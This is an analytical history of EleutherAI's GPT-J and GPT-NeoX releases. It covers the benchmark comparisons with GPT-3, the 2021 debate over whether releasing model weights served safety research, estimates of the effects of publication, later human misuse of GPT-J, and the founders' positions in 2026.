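GPT-J came within two percentage points of the similar-sized GPT-3 on every test and beat it on Winogrande. But OpenAI had measured its own models, and small differences in how the questions are worded can change the scores, so EleutherAI also tested Curie, a GPT-3 model available through OpenAI's API, with its own software. Curie scored slightly lower than GPT-J on LAMBADA and higher on the other three tests, by at most 2.4 points. Some test questions may also have been in the training data, since EleutherAI had not removed them from the Pile before training GPT-J and OpenAI had failed to remove some from GPT-3's data.

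Komatsuzaki published samples of the model's writing, including its failures. The model did well on simple sums, though this is less impressive because the Pile contains mathematics problems. Its proof of an elementary theorem had the right style but made no sense. Its list of facts about geese included the claim that they are "the biggest birds of prey in the world".

GPT-J, unlike GPT-3, was small enough for individuals to run. InfoQ's *EleutherAI Open-Sources Six Billion Parameter GPT-3 Clone GPT-J* quoted Komatsuzaki's estimate that it needed a little over 12 gigabytes of memory, which a good graphics card could provide. In *Import AI 253*, Jack Clark (2021), a co-founder of Anthropic who had previously worked at OpenAI, saw the release as a sign that many groups with different strategies would now develop and spread AI. He found it "quite mysterious" that Google was supplying computing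 power for these replications without really acknowledging it. He wanted to know whether Google's policy was to let such models spread across the internet, and noted that EleutherAI had at least published its reasons. Clark also wrote that GPT-J outperformed the GPT-3 variants other than Curie, but it outperformed only the smaller ones.

GPT-J was still a long way from the original goal. It had 6.05 billion parameters and trained on 402 billion tokens, so the same estimate gives

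6 × 6.05 billion × 402 billion ≈ 1.46 × 10²² operations

Training GPT-J took less than 5% of the computation used for GPT-3. At the same speed, the pod that trained GPT-J in five weeks would have needed about 108 weeks to match GPT-3's total. The group's estimate of at least two years on free TPUs was about right, even though its code had improved a lot since then.

The group trained GPT-NeoX-20B, a 20-billion-parameter model, on CoreWeave's GPUs and released the weights on 9 February 2022. EleutherAI believed the model was the largest general-purpose language model of its kind that anyone could download, but it had about a ninth as many parameters as GPT-3.

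## The July 2021 retrospective and the dispute over releasing the models

EleutherAI published its anniversary post, *What A Long, Strange Trip It's Been*, on 7 July 2021, about a month after GPT-J came out. Leahy, Hallahan, Gao and Biderman wrote the post, which combines a short history with messages copied from the server, memes, generated pictures and reflections by ten members. In one meme, a child asks for OpenAI and the mother says they have OpenAI at home, which turns out to be EleutherAI.

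The retrospective lists the group's achievements as the Pile, the agreement with CoreWeave, the GPT-Neo and GPT-J models, the biology group and the pictures. Gao liked to joke that EleutherAI had the most publications of any Discord server. Leahy thought the group had earned "at least a curious footnote in history".

The anniversary post gives no membership figures or estimate of what the borrowed computing was worth, and it does not mention the pirate library behind Books3. It mentions critics only in a joke about "scaling-deniers", people who doubted that larger models would keep improving. However, EleutherAI's essay *Why Release a Large Language Model?* (2021), which the post links to, acknowledges that people had repeatedly raised reasonable safety concerns about the project.

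### "Always a primary motivation"

The anniversary post has fewer jokes towards the end, where EleutherAI wrote that safety research "was always a primary motivation" and that an open GPT-3 "was never our final ambition". The group wanted to give safety researchers models of their own because companies have an incentive to play down risks and discourage outsiders from probing their models.

The same post opens by describing "a small little tinker project for a few bored nerds". The two descriptions could each fit different people. Leahy had worried about releasing models since 2019, when he withheld his copy of GPT-2, and Gao wrote the group's first alignment post. But only two of the ten reflections, Gao's and Purohit's, mention alignment or safety, and Purohit had started thinking about the subject because of the server.

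For support, the anniversary post cites the essay on release, which discusses whether publishing a model would do more good than harm, not why the group began. The essay does say that members were "by now quite certain" of their answer, which suggests that they had once been less certain. Leahy similarly told the Open Source Initiative that the serious thinking came after the joke.

Later accounts put more weight on access for researchers in general. In its March 2023 announcement of the non-profit, EleutherAI said it had trained large models because "researchers like ourselves" needed hands-on access to them. Later that year, Biderman said in *EleutherAI on AI, Innovation, and the Open Source Ecosystem*, a statement to a US Senate forum, that the founders believed withholding GPT-3 stifled innovation and research into its capabilities, limitations and biases. That aim includes safety research,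 but also much else. "Always" is too strong a word for the role of safety, which was an early interest of some of the leaders and became the group's main public justification for its models once they existed.

The Long Term Future Fund, which makes grants to reduce risks from AI, was unconvinced and turned down an application from Leahy on EleutherAI's behalf. Oliver Habryka, who helps to run the LessWrong forum and was involved in the decision, quoted one of his emails in *Integrity in AI Governance and Advocacy* (2023), a dialogue with OliviaJ on the forum. In the email, he recalled telling Leahy that the work "sure mostly seemed like capabilities-research", meaning work that makes AI more powerful. The fund would have been interested in alignment research by some of the same people.

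Habryka recalled the decision later, in a message critical of Leahy, and gave no date for it. Still, the judgement fits the group's first year, when it produced a dataset, training code, three language models and one alignment post, which appeared five weeks before the anniversary. Funders' views changed when the group's work changed. Biderman later reported that Open Philanthropy, a large foundation, had recommended a grant of $2.6 million over three years for EleutherAI's interpretability research, the study of what goes on inside a model.

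### Did safety researchers need the weights?

The essay's main argument rests on a guess that the first AI system powerful enough to transform society might be little more than a larger GPT-3, with no new scientific idea in its design. If so, researchers could learn about the dangerous system by studying its harmless predecessors, but they would have to do so before it arrived. Interpretability researchers need a model's weights to examine the calculations inside the network. Small models would not always be enough, because some abilities, such as learning from a few examples in the prompt, become noticeable only in large ones.

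EleutherAI was confident that models of GPT-3's size were not "world-endingly dangerous", because GPT-3 already existed and the world had not ended. This is reasonable, but OpenAI was controlling access to GPT-3, so the model's uneventful first year is weaker evidence of what people would do with an unrestricted copy. The argument also applies only to catastrophe, and most of the concern about language models at the time was about spam and propaganda.

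People in alignment raised a more practical objection. They told Leahy to use GPT-2 and asked him to name three experiments that needed a bigger model. In a 2022 interview with the podcaster Michaël Trazzi, he said that he could have named three but that this missed the point. He said he had learned most of what he knew by building large models and staring at them "really hard".

By then he could also cite research that had used the models. David Bau's laboratory had used GPT-J to study how to find and edit the facts stored in a model, research he called excellent, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had used GPT-Neo. Nobody could do Bau's kind of experiment through OpenAI's API, since it involves changing the weights. Bau's team also worked with GPT-2, so the research did not depend entirely on EleutherAI. The releases made such work possible on larger models, which was a real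 benefit, though smaller than the one promised in the essay.

EleutherAI also wrote in the essay that it would not release a model of unprecedented size, "say one quadrillion parameters", because nobody could know what it might do. That is about 5,700 times the size of GPT-3 and 165,000 times the size of GPT-J. The limit shows that EleutherAI did not think everything should be public, but it was too high to affect any decision the group actually faced, and it gives no guidance about models of sizes in between.

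Leahy later offered better evidence of restraint when he told Trazzi that the group had discovered at least two ways of making models more capable before anyone else and had kept them secret. One was chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, and EleutherAI later published that idea. Leahy's account is the only evidence of the secrecy, and it seems inconsistent with a server where almost everyone could read almost everything.

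### The 99% claim and OpenAI's lead

In its essay, EleutherAI claimed that more than 99% of the harm from GPT-3 came from publishing the paper. The paper had shown that a simple design kept improving as it grew, so anyone with enough money could now build a similar model. EleutherAI compared this to the atomic bomb, whose only secret was said to be that it could be built.

The group also argued that the most dangerous 1% of bad actors would do more than 99% of the damage, and that these actors could afford their own models. Withholding weights would therefore stop only those who did little of the damage. The group gave no calculation for either percentage, so the claim is best read as meaning that a few bad actors would do nearly all the damage.

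Governments and large companies could copy GPT-3 from the paper, but a small group of fraudsters could not, and a free download helps the fraudsters most. EleutherAI tried to address this by arguing that if "random volunteers on the internet" could put together such a model, then just about anyone could. But the volunteers had not done so by mid-2021, and they never trained a model of GPT-3's size. GPT-J had taken less than 5% of GPT-3's computation, on chips that Google lent them.

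The essay also cited an estimate by OpenAI that it had a lead of about six months, at best, over anyone replicating its work. EleutherAI named six models as evidence that others were catching up:

- Nvidia's Megatron-LM and Microsoft's Turing-NLG both came out before the GPT-3 paper and had less than a tenth as many parameters.
- Google's Switch Transformer and the Chinese model Wudao 2.0 had over a trillion parameters each, but used the "experts" design that EleutherAI itself had called inferior.
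- Huawei's PanGu-α and the Korean company Naver's HyperCLOVA had about 200 billion parameters each and were the only close matches. They appeared in April and May 2021, 11 and 12 months after the GPT-3 paper.

On the public record, OpenAI's lead was therefore closer to a year, but its actual lead was shorter. DeepMind finished training Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model, in December 2020, about seven months after the GPT-3 paper, and announced it a year later. Six months was a good estimate for the richest laboratories. Everyone else had to wait about two years for a downloadable model of GPT-3's size, until Meta released OPT-175B to researchers in May 2022. The paper did quickly give the technology to well-funded organisations, as EleutherAI argued, but whether somebody published the weights mattered a great deal to people without a supercomputer.

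### How much publication helped later developers

Ben Cottier, a researcher at the think tank Rethink Priorities, tried in 2022 to put numbers on these effects. Cottier studied nine large language models, including EleutherAI's GPT-NeoX-20B, and estimated how much faster developers had worked, or could have worked, because of what others published. Some of the estimates concern things that really were public, and others imagine that they had been:

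| Published material | Effect | Best guess | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3's training settings (public) | Less computing needed to replicate GPT-3 | 8% | 1–20% |
| GPT-3's training code (imagined) | GPT-NeoX-20B finished sooner | 2 months | 1–6 months |
| GPT-3's training code (imagined) | OPT-175B finished sooner | 2 weeks | 1–6 weeks |
| A large enough dataset, with processing code (imagined) | GPT-NeoX-20B finished sooner | 4 weeks | 1–10 weeks |
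| Weights of OPT-175B and BLOOM, the BigScience model (public or planned) | Faster progress on practical tasks | 2 weeks | 0–2 months |

The training settings include how far to adjust the weights at each step. Developers usually find good values through trial runs, which are expensive. Cottier estimated that already knowing the settings would save someone replicating GPT-3 about $440,000. EleutherAI copied settings from GPT-3 for its 20-billion-parameter model because it could not afford to search for its own.

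Cottier concluded that openly published weights probably had not done much to speed up the next generation of models. The leading companies already had better models, and a shortage of computing power and skilled people held them back. This supports part of EleutherAI's case, that the leaders' papers mattered more than what others released a year or two later. It doesn't support a figure like 99%. Cottier's numbers are also one researcher's guesses, though Cottier consulted people who had trained large models.

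The released models in the table are also larger and later than the ones in dispute. OPT-175B had about 29 times as many parameters as GPT-J, so a leading laboratory could learn even less from GPT-J. But Cottier's estimate for OPT-175B and BLOOM was low partly because similar models became available soon afterwards, whereas the public had very little else like GPT-J when it came out. GPT-J may therefore have made more difference to outsiders than a much bigger model did a year later.

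The Pile may have helped a large company more directly than any of the group's models did. Meta used part of it to train OPT-175B, and Cottier thought this might have saved Meta more than a week.

### Secrecy and public debate

The essay's remaining argument was about propaganda and fake text. EleutherAI called language models "Photoshop for text". People had learned to live with doctored photographs without banning the software, and the group thought they would have to do the same with machine-written prose. Paid troll farms were already cheap, and social media algorithms already spread falsehoods. A company that put its model behind a paid API could claim to have made the world safer while giving up almost nothing, which EleutherAI compared to "security theatre".

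The essay's argument that troll farms were a bigger threat than language models in 2021 is persuasive, but it is weaker as a reason to release a model, because language models could still do harm. The essay also proposed no defence that would be ready before the weights were released. Nobody could recall the weights once people had downloaded them, whereas OpenAI could cut off a customer who abused GPT-3.

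People did misuse GPT-J. In 2022 the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher, on whose Discord server Purohit had first heard of EleutherAI, trained it further on posts from 4chan's politics board. He then used it to post about 15,000 messages there in a day, without disclosing that a program was writing them. In 2023 SlashNext, a security company, reported that WormGPT, a paid tool for writing fraudulent emails, ran on GPT-J. Neither incident was a disaster, and the fraudsters could soon have switched to other open models, but both involved the small operators that the essay had largely dismissed.

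Later evidence better supports the suspicion about companies' motives. In October 2022 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the board in an email that he wanted to release a model about as capable as GPT-3 that people could run on their own computers. The email emerged in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, and the programmer Simon Willison (2026) reproduced part of it. Altman wanted to act before Stability AI or someone else did. He thought the release would discourage rivals from publishing similarly powerful models and make it harder for new projects to raise money. By then, he evidently did not think a model of that ability was too dangerous to publish. The email is weaker evidence of OpenAI's views in 2020, when the company knew much less about how people would use GPT-3.

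The essay doesn't address the argument that had changed Leahy's mind in 2019, that releasing even a poor model would weaken the habit of caution among researchers. He was concerned about the example a release would set for later, more dangerous models, and that concern applied at least as strongly to GPT-J, which was a good model. Leahy told the Open Source Initiative in 2022 that several groups loosely associated with EleutherAI now believed in releasing everything, and that he strongly disagreed with them.

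### Leahy's defence and Trazzi's tally

By 2022 Leahy was defending the releases with some reservations. He told Trazzi that "it may have been a mistake to release GPT-J," though he did not think it was. He rejected the charge that EleutherAI had sped up the field by drawing attention to large models. He thought everyone at OpenAI, Google Brain and DeepMind had grasped the importance of scale very quickly, and only the alignment community had been slow to notice.

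He was proudest of the group's effect on people. EleutherAI had made alignment a respectable subject among machine-learning researchers, who might otherwise have ignored "some weird thing some people in Berkeley think about". Several professors who came for the large models became convinced that alignment mattered. Five core members had changed jobs as a direct result of EleutherAI, and four of them had gone into alignment, presumably including Leahy and Black, who founded Conjecture. Five is a very small sample, however, and it excludes core members who stayed in their old jobs.

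Trazzi then attempted a tally in the comments under the interview. The unit was the harm done by publishing the GPT-3 paper, which counted as −1. Trazzi gave each effect of EleutherAI a range that was meant to have an 80% chance of containing the true value:

| Effect | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing the Pile | −0.4 | −0.1 |
| Interesting researchers in larger models | −0.1 | −0.025 |
| Models the group might release in future | −1 | −0.1 |
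| Publishing GPT-J | −0.4 | 0.2 |
| Interesting machine-learning researchers in alignment | 0.2 | 1 |
| Core members moving into alignment | 0.25 | 1 |
| Interesting alignment researchers in existing AI systems | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Providing a place where both groups could talk | 0.35 | 0.8 |
| **Sum** | **−1** | **3.275** |

Trazzi added up each column, while admitting that probabilities do not work this way, and reported an 80% chance that the total lay between −1 and 3.275. Trazzi concluded that EleutherAI was "plausibly net good".

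The trouble is that the total reaches −1 only if things go badly on all eight lines at once, or if some go even worse to make up for the others. If the effects are independent, good and bad luck will partly cancel out, and the total will usually land nearer the middle. Suppose each range is the central 80% of a bell curve. The middle of the total is then the sum of the eight midpoints, about 1.14. To find the distance from there to either end, square half the width of each range, add the squares and take the square root:

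√(0.15² + 0.0375² + 0.45² + 0.3² + 0.4² + 0.375² + 0.2² + 0.225²) ≈ 0.84

The 80% range for the total is therefore about 0.3 to 2.0, and Trazzi's wider range would contain the answer about 99.9% of the time. Adding the endpoints is correct only if all eight effects rise and fall together. They probably don't, because a more influential EleutherAI would have done more good by spreading interest in alignment and more harm by spreading interest in larger models.

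The corrected range is entirely above zero, which looks even better for EleutherAI, but it offers only weak reassurance because correcting the arithmetic doesn't remove bias in the guesses. Several of the benefits overlap, and the largest are based on what Leahy had just said in the interview.

The tally is also less favourable to the releases than to the group. The three entries for publishing (the Pile, GPT-J and future models) add up to between −1.8 and 0. All the clear benefits come from bringing people together and changing what they worked on. A defender could reply that few of those people would have joined a server that never released anything. Trazzi, who was sympathetic, still thought GPT-J alone might have done up to 40% as much harm as the GPT-3 paper. If the 99% claim were right, everything anyone did after the paper would account for only about 1% of the harm.

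Trazzi also wondered what else the founders could have done once volunteers had spent months on the work, since they could hardly delete the server or tell everyone that the models would stay private. Another commenter replied that this was a good description of how people end up creating catastrophic risks.

### Leahy and Biderman in 2026

Leahy now campaigns against building the most powerful systems. Conjecture wound down in 2026, and he became US director of ControlAI, a non-profit that works to prevent human extinction from AI. Ashby (2026), in *AI Whistleblower WARNS They Are Not Telling You What's Coming*, summarised his argument that every country should outlaw superintelligence because it would destroy whoever built it. This position is much stricter than the one he held in 2021, but it concerns the kind of system he had always said nobody should release.

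Biderman, who still runs EleutherAI, has also become more worried about frontier models while continuing to defend open access. The blogger Antoine Buteau collected Biderman's remarks on the podcast *The Information Bottleneck* in August 2026. If the goal were to make the world as safe as possible, Biderman said, people should not be developing frontier models, "just full stop". Biderman also saw no reason to think that wide access to AI would help computer attackers more than defenders in the long run. In the 2023 Senate statement, Biderman had argued that the safety filters on commercial models were better at making them look safe than at making them safe.

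EleutherAI now researches safeguards for open-weight models, the problem its 2021 essay left open. It lists this work alongside its datasets and training code.
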